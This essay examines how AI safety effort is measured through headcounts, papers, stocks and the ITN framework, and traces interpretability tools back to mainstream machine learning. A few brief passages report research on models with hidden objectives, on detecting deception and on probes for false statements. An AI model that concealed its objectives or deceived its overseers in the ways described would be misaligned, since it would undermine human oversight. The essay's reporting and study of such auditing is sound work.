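# How Mainstream Machine Learning Research Counts Towards AI Safety Effort

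## What is the stock of AI safety effort, and why does its size matter?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence under human control and prevent it from doing catastrophic harm. Researchers study how to work out what a trained system is computing internally, train systems to behave as people intend, and test them for dangerous behaviour. The field is much smaller than machine learning as a whole and borrows heavily from it. Academics and company researchers with other aims built much of what safety researchers use, including the models themselves.

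People who want to do as much good as they can with a career or a donation often favour problems that few others work on, and AI safety has long looked like one of these. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech names neglectedness (how few resources already go to a problem) as a big reason why effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, took up AI safety. But the counts behind the judgement that AI safety is neglected mostly cover people who say they work on it. Also counting the mainstream research that safety depends on would give a different number, and how much the difference matters depends on what the number is used for.

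### The formula

Its main use is in a formula for comparing causes. Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that later became the funder Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote on research priorities for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted that form, and the standard account is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, an article mostly from 2017. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* writes the three factors out as ratios. Let G be the good done, S the percentage of the problem that gets solved, I the percentage by which resources rise, and N the number of extra people or dollars. With 80,000 Hours' names for the factors, the ratios are:

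- Scale = G / S
- Solvability = S / I
- Neglectedness = I / N

Multiplying the three cancels S between the first and second, and I between the second and third. This leaves G / N, the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what a donor or job-seeker wants to know.

Suppose a thousand people work on a disease, curing it would save a million years of healthy life, and a 1% increase in staff would solve 0.1% of the problem. Adding one person increases staff by 0.1%, which solves 0.01% of the problem and saves 100 years. If ten thousand people worked on the disease and the other two factors stayed the same, adding one person would save only 10 years.

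80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where a tenfold difference is worth two points. A problem with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness, one with 1,000 gets 6, and one with 10,000 gets 4. The organisation is reasonably confident in ranking one problem above another when their total scores differ by 4 or more, and treats a gap of 3 or less as a close call. If nothing else in the sum changed, undercounting the people on a problem a hundredfold would add 4 points to its total, enough to rank it with reasonable confidence above a problem that should have tied with it.

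Solvability is harder to score. 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem a doubling of effort would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only an additional 1% where it is slow.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, points out that because the formula's middle terms cancel, one could put any quantity in the numerator and denominator, such as the number of dragons in Westeros, and get the same answer. It adds that solvability is undefined for a problem nobody has worked on, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. 80,000 Hours replied that solvability is an elasticity, which in economics means the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

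The complaint is correct as algebra, because the formula is an identity and an identity cannot show that small fields are good places to work. Neglectedness is useful only alongside a further claim about the world, that solvability stays roughly steady as a field grows. If 1% more effort solves about the same share of the problem whether the field has a hundred people or ten thousand, then one extra person achieves about a hundred times more in the smaller field. If solvability rises or falls steeply with the size of the field, headcount is a much weaker guide to what an extra person would achieve. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) similarly argues that the number of people or dollars already on a problem is easy to measure but matters only as a proxy for how good the remaining opportunities are, and that the curve connecting the two can have different scales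 and shapes.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

People usually assume that the returns on that curve are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort produces the same amount of progress. Some kind of diminishing return is plausible, because people tend to take the best opportunities first. *Areas of endeavour*, by Cotton-Barratt, gives the main theoretical argument for the more specific claim that returns are logarithmic.

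A research field can be modelled as a collection of separate problems, each with a benefit and a difficulty, which is the amount of work needed to solve it. Suppose ten problems take about one person-year each, ten take about ten, and ten take about a hundred, and that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, the first batch takes 10 person-years, the second 100 and the third 1,000, but each batch brings the same benefit. Progress therefore comes in equal steps for each tenfold rise in effort and, if the difficulties are spread smoothly enough, for each doubling.

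Cotton-Barratt lists several assumptions behind the argument. The problems' difficulties must range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and must not correlate much with their benefits. The problems should be one-off and not too similar to one another. Their benefits must not be too heavy-tailed, which rules out a field where one discovery is worth far more than the next biggest.

Researchers do not know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also works through two extremes. In one, researchers know everything and pick problems in order of benefit per unit of effort, which again gives roughly logarithmic returns, though perhaps over a different range. In the other, they know nothing and work on all the problems at once, and returns fall off more slowly. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, the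 value of an extra unit of work would halve as the total goes from 1,000 units to 2,000, but when researchers know nothing it falls only by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 such problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, the factor is 1.9, close to the logarithmic 2. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the discrepancy owes more to the model than to real research. It arises because solved problems leave fewer to work on, whereas in real fields new questions tend to arise as the field grows.

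Cotton-Barratt writes that the approximation can break down, particularly towards the beginning or end of a field. At the beginning there may be no problems easy enough for a small effort to solve, and at the end there may be few problems left. The first possibility could apply to AI safety, which is a young field if one counts only the people who say they belong to it.

The ban on heavy tails may matter more. *Against neglectedness* uses AI safety as an example of a problem where the value might arrive all at once, because a nearly correct solution could still end in disaster. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, the essay argues, every unit of work contributes equally and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant. That is right when somebody knows the amount. When nobody does, the logarithm comes back by another route. Cotton-Barratt also considers a single problem whose difficulty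 is uncertain over several orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible value x to a highest y, with equal probability on each doubling in between. The chance of having solved it by the time total effort reaches E is then

ln(E/x) / ln(y/x).

If the problem might take anything from a thousand to a million person-years, each doubling of total effort adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. An exception is when the solution is known to include a large, predictable amount of routine work, in which case the first few doublings add almost nothing.

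There are two separate arguments for logarithmic returns, one about fields of many problems and one about ignorance of a single problem. Neither shows that returns are always logarithmic. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post on the same mathematics, associates logarithmic returns with a distribution in which the density of opportunities falls with the square of their cost-effectiveness; other distributions give other curves. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compares the pattern with some real examples and recommends it as a first approximation. It is a reasonable default for people who know little about the structure of a field, but only until they know more.

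### The value of one more unit

With the logarithm in place, the value of extra effort follows in two lines. Write E for the effort stock, all the relevant effort added up over the years, and k for a constant that captures how readily the problem yields to work. Then

progress = k ln E.

Doubling the stock adds k ln(2E) − k ln E = k ln 2, whatever E was to begin with. The marginal return, the extra progress from one more unit of effort, is the derivative:

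marginal return = k / E.

If each doubling of the stock solves 10% of a problem, then k is 10% divided by ln 2, or about 14.4%. With a stock of 1,000 person-years, one more person-year solves about 0.0144% of the problem. With a stock of 10,000, it solves about 0.00144%, a tenth as much. Solving the next 10% of the problem takes another 1,000 person-years in the first case and another 10,000 in the second.

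*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) arrived at the same three factors without setting out to reproduce the cause-comparison formula. Its expression is kB/E, where B is the benefit of a solution and E is the stock of effort. B corresponds to scale, k to solvability and 1/E to neglectedness. If k is right but the true stock is ten times the figure used for E, the calculation overstates the value of one more researcher tenfold.

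### Stock and flow

E in that expression is a stock, but the figures people quote for AI safety are nearly always flows, either the number of people working on it now or the amount funders spend on it in a year. 80,000 Hours' definition of neglectedness also refers to the resources currently going to a problem.

The stock is easy to calculate from the yearly flow when effort has grown at a steady rate. If the yearly flow is R and it has grown by a fraction f each year, Cotton-Barratt shows that the stock is R / (1 − 1/(1+f)), or roughly R/f when f is small. A field of 500 people has a stock of 2,500 person-years if it has grown by 25% a year, but 10,500 if it has grown by 5% a year. These two fields look equally neglected by headcount, but under k/E an extra person-year achieves about four times as much in the faster-growing one, provided k is the same. Headcount is therefore a safe substitute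 for the stock only when comparing fields that have grown at similar rates.

Sometimes the flow is nevertheless the right number to use. Suppose other people will go on funding a problem at a steadily growing rate whatever one donor does. The donor's money then mainly brings the solution forward, and the more everyone else spends each year, the less time it saves. In this version of the model Cotton-Barratt finds that the expected benefit per extra dollar is approximately

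pB / (R ln(y/E)),

where p is the chance that the problem gives way by the time total spending reaches y, and B is now the benefit of having the solution a year earlier. The worked example is nuclear fusion. With $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success within a hundredfold increase in resources, each extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit. Here the yearly flow does most of the work and the stock appears only inside a logarithm. Whichever version suits AI safety better, somebody still has to decide whose work belongs in R and in E.

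### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours distinguishes between direct and indirect effort on a problem. Direct effort is the work of groups who are consciously trying to solve it. Indirect effort comes from people who have another purpose, such as making a profit or solving a related problem, but whose work helps anyway. In AI safety, direct effort is the work of people whose stated aim is to make advanced AI safe, and indirect effort includes any mainstream machine learning research that turns out to be useful to them.

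80,000 Hours uses ageing as an example. Very few research institutes try to prevent the causes of physical ageing, as opposed to treating diseases that come with it, like cancer and Alzheimer's, so the problem looks highly neglected if only direct effort is counted. But biomedical research as a whole is vastly bigger, and many parts of it answer related questions or develop methods that ageing researchers can use. Although this wider research is not well targeted at ageing, 80,000 Hours thinks it probably accounts for most of the progress on preventing ageing.

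80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when it scores neglectedness. It leaves out indirect effort, such as the work of the biomedical researchers, because this is hard to measure and even harder to adjust for usefulness. Instead, it expects the solvability score to account for indirect effort. If other people have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the small direct field will solve less of the problem, so the solvability score should be lower. The organisation adds that one could instead use a weighted measure of all effort, which should give roughly the same answer if applied to both neglectedness and solvability.

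Its figures for AI follow the same convention. *New 80,000 Hours estimate* (2023), a post estimating how many people work to reduce AI risk, leaves out indirect work and refers readers to the framework for the reason. It also leaves out machine learning engineers who build systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* cautions that a 2025 count may be too low because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety.

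AI safety, like ageing research, is a small field with a stated aim alongside a much larger field that supplies many of its tools. If mainstream machine learning research helps make AI safe, is the stock of safety effort far larger than the number of safety researchers suggests, and does that make one more safety researcher less valuable?

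## How much effort has there been, depending on who is counted?

### People at safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count of direct effort, organisation by organisation. It estimates that 67 active organisations have 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research, where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time. About 500 more FTEs do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's previous count, from 2022, had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

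McAleese guessed each organisation's FTEs intuitively after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published research. The largest technical entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and most of the others are nonprofits, start-ups and university groups with ten people or fewer. An exponential curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 gives 21% annual growth in technical FTEs.

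These are numbers of people at organisations known for AI safety, which is not quite the same as the number of people working on it. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group on the list, objected that many academics do safety work without using the label, and put the centre's technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the table. McAleese accepted the general point and described the total as a proxy for the size of the field. Some of the non-technical entries are probably too high. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 FTEs, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work bears on the governance of very advanced AI.

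The figures for past years are less certain. The 2025 analysis shows more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas the 2022 version showed fewer than 50. One commenter noticed that the revisions always went upwards and inferred that the true number today is probably also 50 to 100% higher than the current figure, which would be between 900 and 1,200.

McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions. The new list includes more organisations, which suggests that others are still missing. The method for estimating past years also changed. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew linearly, while the 2025 model assumes that each has had its current number of staff since the year it was founded. The 2025 model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, and they make up more than half of the roughly 50 FTEs shown for 2015. A commenter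 who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high. The change in method inflates past estimates without implying that anyone is missing today, so the commenter's correction of 50 to 100% is probably too large.

Inflated early figures also make growth look slower than it was. A rise from 300 FTEs in 2022 to 604 in 2025 works out to 26% a year, not 21%, although some of that increase must come from the longer list.

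Hilton (2023), in 80,000 Hours' *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 people (90% confidence interval: 200 to 1,000), three quarters of them in technical research. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of around 1,000 people doing research into AI alignment and control, meaning research on making AI systems act as intended and on limiting the damage if they do not. A footnote traces this figure to McAleese's 1,100, so it is not an independent estimate. Nearly half of those 1,100 people work on governance, advocacy and other non-technical matters, so 600 is the closer match for alignment and control research alone.

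80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand" people, well above 1,100, focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can compete with humans at almost all intellectual work. It does not list who they are. To show how small this number is, the article notes that a single conservation charity, Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

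### Safety staff at the large companies

McAleese's figures for the leading AI companies surprised commenters most. One asked why the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that the figures cover teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what a trained system computes internally), and could leave out many staff who work on safety some of the time.

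A newer count is much higher. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column published in March, gives a "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The summary lists about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

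The figure of 200 people at OpenAI is about thirteen times McAleese's figure from six months earlier, and hiring is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Mentat notes that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety (handling product abuse) and policy are different jobs. If Olson's 373 replaced the 85 FTEs that McAleese gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, the technical total would rise from 604 to about 890. This total is best treated as an upper figure, because some of the added people may work on spam, self-harm or fraud rather than on keeping advanced AI under control.

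The choice of definition can also change the apparent trend. In August 2024 a former OpenAI researcher said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The number of people at the company with any kind of safety role could have risen over the same months. In July 2026, when its head of safety left, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Shared management makes it even harder for outsiders to decide which researchers to count.

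### Papers

Counting publications doesn't require knowing who works where, and it includes academics whom lists of safety organisations miss. The difficulty is deciding which papers are about safety, and two large counts use very different criteria.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, uses the broader definition of safety research. Its report *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Output grew about 33% a year, roughly quadrupling over each period, but its share stayed at about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too.

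ETO trained a machine learning model to identify the articles, using a deliberately broad definition that includes security and related concerns. Prominent research clusters included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a system's training data. Only some of this work matters for keeping advanced AI under control. ETO warns that the model sometimes produces false positives. The data also exclude articles published only in Chinese and companies' unpublished research.

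In the later data, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Citations do not measure usefulness to safety, but they do suggest that the broad total is not mostly work that nobody reads.

A narrower count, released in 2026, covers every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The AI safety class covered risks from the most advanced systems and from misalignment. Fairness was a second class, truthfulness, reliability and explainability together formed a third, and general capabilities included everything else. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

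| Year | Safety's share | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Under this classification, 215 papers from 2019 to 2023 count as safety research, while ETO counts 45,000 over a period only one year longer. ETO covers far more journals and conferences, and much of what it counts would fall into the other classes here. The conference figures are also low because they omit workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a good deal of safety research appears.

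The steep rise since 2023 may partly reflect a change in vocabulary. The language model classified papers by their titles and abstracts alone, so an author who began to describe robustness work in terms of AI safety could move a paper into the safety class without changing the research. Relabelling alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase, but the 25-fold rise in safety's share does not necessarily mean that relevant work grew 25-fold.

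To identify who was behind the papers, a second search matched their full text against a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with retrievable text had a real connection, including 5 of 9 in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. Papers without a connection therefore rose from 4 to 804 between those years, which accounts for about 85% of the growth.

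Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019, but the share for 2026 is more reliable. The 2026 share is a lower bound, because the search covered only first-page affiliations and the start of the acknowledgements, and could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. Even if the true share were twice as high, more than two thirds of the safety papers at these conferences in 2026 would have come from people not covered by a list of safety organisations and funders.

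The classification cannot show whether those people's effort is direct or indirect, because it is based on a paper's subject and not its authors' aims. A university researcher who studies how to stop chatbots giving out dangerous instructions might be worried about catastrophe, or might just find it a good research problem.

Credit for a single paper is also hard to assign. The fellowship programme MATS led 48 of the safety papers, the Montreal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42, although the rules for assigning a lead organisation favoured non-companies. Counting any affiliation raises Google DeepMind's total to 107, with OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers (about 5% of the total), the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Philanthropists who fund safety for its own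 sake therefore seem to have directly funded only a small part of this literature.

### From yearly flows to a stock

The headcounts are flows, and the formula for the value of one more researcher needs a stock. Let R(t) be the effort in year t, K(t) the stock at the end of that year, and δ the depreciation rate, the fraction of the old stock that stops being useful each year. Then

K(t) = (1−δ) K(t−1) + R(t).

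With no depreciation, this just adds up the years. If effort has long grown by a fraction f each year, the stock grows at the same rate, so last year's stock was K(t)/(1+f). Substituting that into the equation and solving for K gives

K = R (1+f) / (f+δ).

If there are 604 FTEs after steady annual growth of 21%, and past work does not depreciate, the stock of effort, K, is 604 × 1.21 / 0.21, or about 3,500 person-years. Another year of the same growth would add 731 person-years and bring the stock to about 4,200.

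McAleese's table allows a rough check. If every organisation, including the three that have closed, had its listed staff from its first year, the total again comes to about 3,500. This agreement is limited evidence, because the 21% growth rate comes from a curve fitted to the same back-projected numbers. If each organisation instead began with one person and grew linearly, the total is only about 1,900. Assumptions about the early years therefore change the total by nearly a factor of two, even before any dispute about who belongs on the list.

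Depreciation matters about as much. Some old safety research loses its value when the systems it concerned go out of use, although a good general method or a clear statement of a problem can last. δ has no accepted value for AI safety. A rate of 10% a year reduces the stock from 3,500 person-years to about 2,400, and 20% reduces it to about 1,800.

Depreciation also shrinks the difference between old fields and young ones. Without it, a field of 500 people that has grown by 5% a year has more than four times the stock of a field of the same size that has grown by 25% a year. At 20% depreciation, the two stocks are about 2,100 and 1,400 person-years, so the older field has only one and a half times as much. The faster research goes out of date, the better current headcount is as a proxy for the stock.

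The conference papers differ because most of them are new. About three quarters of the 2,328 date from 2025 and 2026, so depreciation of 20% a year would lower the stock only to about 1,900. The undepreciated stock has quadrupled from 585 papers at the end of 2024, which is two doublings in under two years. A headcount stock growing at 21% a year takes more than three and a half years to double once. If each doubling brings equal progress, people who measure effort in papers should think the field has advanced much further since 2024 than people who measure it in researchers.

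### Why the counts do not convert

| Boundary | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working directly on existential risk from AI | about 400 (200 to 1,000) | 2023 | Hilton |
| Technical staff at safety organisations | 604 FTEs | 2025 | McAleese |
| Technical and non-technical staff | about 1,100 FTEs | 2025 | McAleese |
| Safety staff at four AI companies | about 373 people | 2026 | Olson, via Mentat |
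| People focused on the main AGI risks | a few thousand | undated | 80,000 Hours |
| Conference safety papers with a known safety organisation or funder | about 600 | 2019–2026 | conference classification |
| All conference safety papers | 2,328 | 2019–2026 | conference classification |
| Safety-related articles, broadly defined | about 45,000 | 2018–2023 | ETO |
| Government and grant money for alignment and control | about $1 billion a year | undated | 80,000 Hours |

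Papers and headcount can't be reliably converted into one unit at a fixed rate, such as two papers per researcher per year, because the ratio between them is not stable. Papers with a known safety organisation or funder behind them rose 30-fold, from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, while headcount growing at 21% a year would less than quadruple over seven years. Either safety staff now write many more conference papers each, or much of this work comes from academics with a safety grant or mentor, whom the headcount leaves out. One paper may also take a student a few months while another takes a large team a year, and some of the companies' safety work never becomes a paper.

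The funding estimate doesn't match the headcounts either. Dividing $1 billion by 1,000 people gives $1 million each, far more than a researcher at a university or nonprofit usually costs. 80,000 Hours describes the $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude figure and an upper estimate. The figure covers only government and grant funding, whereas companies pay many of the people in the headcounts. Research budgets also pay for computing power, and a project that trains large models can cost many times as much per person as theoretical work.

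Even the direction of the trend depends on what is counted. A commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 30 to 40% a year, which would mean direct effort is falling behind. ETO's share held steady at 2% up to 2023, and the conference share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026. All three could be true if much of the recent growth came from mainstream researchers taking up safety topics, as the affiliations in the conference papers suggest.

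None of these totals includes mainstream research on other subjects. The three conferences accepted 53,466 papers outside the safety class, and 80,000 Hours estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI, several times the number of technical safety staff. How much of this work belongs in the stock of safety effort depends on what safety researchers have used from it.

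## Where did the tools of interpretability research come from?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* calls this kind of transparency the most obvious overlap between work on capabilities, the safety of present systems and AGI alignment. It was also a core mechanism in 6 of the 11 alignment proposals that the safety researcher Evan Hubinger had summarised by 2020. If mainstream machine learning has a large spillover into safety, meaning that research done for other purposes also benefits safety, interpretability is a good place to look for it.

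A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. In many layers, each number belongs to a single unit, or neuron. Researchers can record every activation while a language model processes a sentence, but they still have to work out what the numbers mean. Three families of tools for this began outside AI safety.

### Sparse dictionary learning

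In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field built a model of vision to explain why cells in the brain's first visual area respond to edges at particular places and angles. Their program learned a set of basic patterns, a "dictionary", from photographs of natural scenes. It had to rebuild each small patch of a photograph by adding together only a few patterns. The patterns it learned looked like short edges, much like those the cells respond to.

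Machine learning researchers later did something similar with small neural networks, sparse autoencoders. *Position* (2025), a paper on what these networks are good for, describes work from 2011 onwards that trained them on images and again found features such as edges. In a language model, a sparse autoencoder takes the activations h of one layer, turns them into a longer list of numbers z, and rebuilds h from z as closely as it can:

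z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d, while f is a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z, multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of the entries to zero. Each entry in z is a feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction in activation space.

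Suppose a layer has two neurons, and some concept always produces the activations (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary with one feature per neuron can reconstruct them exactly, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 and a penalty of 1.4λ. A dictionary with a feature pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct them with a single strength of 1 and a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, whose feature matches the concept rather than a neuron. (This comparison assumes that every column of W_d has length one. Without such a limit, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging the columns.) *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers find out what a feature stands for by looking for the inputs that activate it most, or by changing the activations along its direction and observing the effect.

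Machine learning researchers applied sparse coding to language well before safety researchers took it up. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. They found that the embedding of a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per meaning, and that sparse coding can recover the separate vectors. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the field by the interpretability researchers Saphra and Wiegreffe, lists further work on sparse coding in language processing from 2018 onwards.

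Safety-focused researchers took up sparse autoencoders because some neurons were hard to interpret. From 2020, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI, several of whom later moved to Anthropic, tried to reverse engineer networks into "circuits", groups of connected neurons that carry out a recognisable task. Some neurons seemed to have several unrelated jobs. The best-known example, from a network that classified images, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations. A sparse autoencoder suited this problem because it is designed to find more directions than there are neurons.

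Two groups published results on language models in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, found features that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods, using far less computing power than it took to train the models. Cunningham's group hoped to contribute to "enumerative safety", a guarantee against behaviour such as deception based on a complete list of a model's features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic split 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind test, a human rater scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons.

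Anthropic then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. In an early test of practical use in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the autoencoders were useful but may not have been necessary.

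### Probing classifiers

A probe tests whether a layer's activations contain some particular piece of information. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained simple classifiers on the separate layers of image networks and found that the deeper the layer, the easier it was to tell the classes apart. For a yes-or-no question, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To test whether a model represents grammatical number, for example, a researcher records h for many sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, and fits w and b while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the information is present in that layer in a simple form.

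Academic researchers in language processing also began to use probes in 2016. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many early papers found that lower layers represent local features of a sentence. The first BlackBoxNLP workshop, on analysing language networks, took place in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had an interpretability track.

The same academics found serious faults in probing. Without proper experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels as a control. If the probe learns those labels equally well, its accuracy reflects how much a classifier can memorise and is little evidence about the model. Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, so researchers began to remove or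 alter the information and check whether the output changed.

Safety researchers applied probes to new questions, above all whether a model's activations reveal that it is saying something false. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels for what is true. It takes a question in two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and trains a probe whose outputs p⁺ and p⁻ minimise

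(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. Using logical consistency in place of labels was an ingenious addition, but the underlying tool was a standard probe.

### Saliency and attribution

Saliency methods show which parts of an input mattered most to a network's output, usually as a heat map over an image. The simplest version takes the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For the network f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (3, −1), so the first input matters three times as much as the second and pushes the output in the opposite direction.

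Those two numbers are also the toy network's weights, so new weights would give a new explanation. Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this observation into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compared the heat maps before and after. A second test compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data, so the maps could look convincing without revealing anything about what the network had learned.

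Some methods passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) examined eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the model's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that only one of several objects determined the label. This weakens the case against that method, but passing does not prove that a map is right, since nobody knows what the correct map would be for ordinary images.

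The circuits programme defined itself against saliency. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were attracting growing scepticism. Gradients later came back in a different role. To find out whether a component inside a network matters, a researcher can replace its activation a with another value a′ and measure the change in some output M. Doing this separately for millions of components is slow, but the approximation

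change in M ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

gives an estimate for all of them from a single set of gradients. The mathematics is that of a saliency map, but it now applies to the network's internal parts instead of the pixels, and researchers can check the most important estimates by making the replacement for real.

### The dispute over credit

In 2023, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper argued in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that the safety community had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of research. Casper's main example is superposition. Deep learning researchers had studied the mixing of concepts across neurons since 2012 under the name "entanglement", with enough papers to fill a survey, and Arora and colleagues had used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" for word embeddings in 2016. Casper thinks the early circuits papers engaged little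 with this literature, and that the new vocabulary kept two groups working on the same problem from learning from each other. Casper also describes the method of Burns and colleagues as contrastive probing under another name, and reports often hearing people in the community tell junior researchers to start projects without reading much first.

Some of Casper's examples are stronger than others. He compares reverse engineering a network with program synthesis, which means automatically writing programs to fit a specification. One reader replied that calling this "reinventing" was far too strong. That seems right, because two problems can be similar without any method carrying over from one to the other. Superposition is a better example, since both the idea and the terminology were already in print. Another reader defended reinvention as valuable in itself. It can be valuable if a fresh start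 leads somewhere new, but researchers can also start afresh when they know the earlier work.

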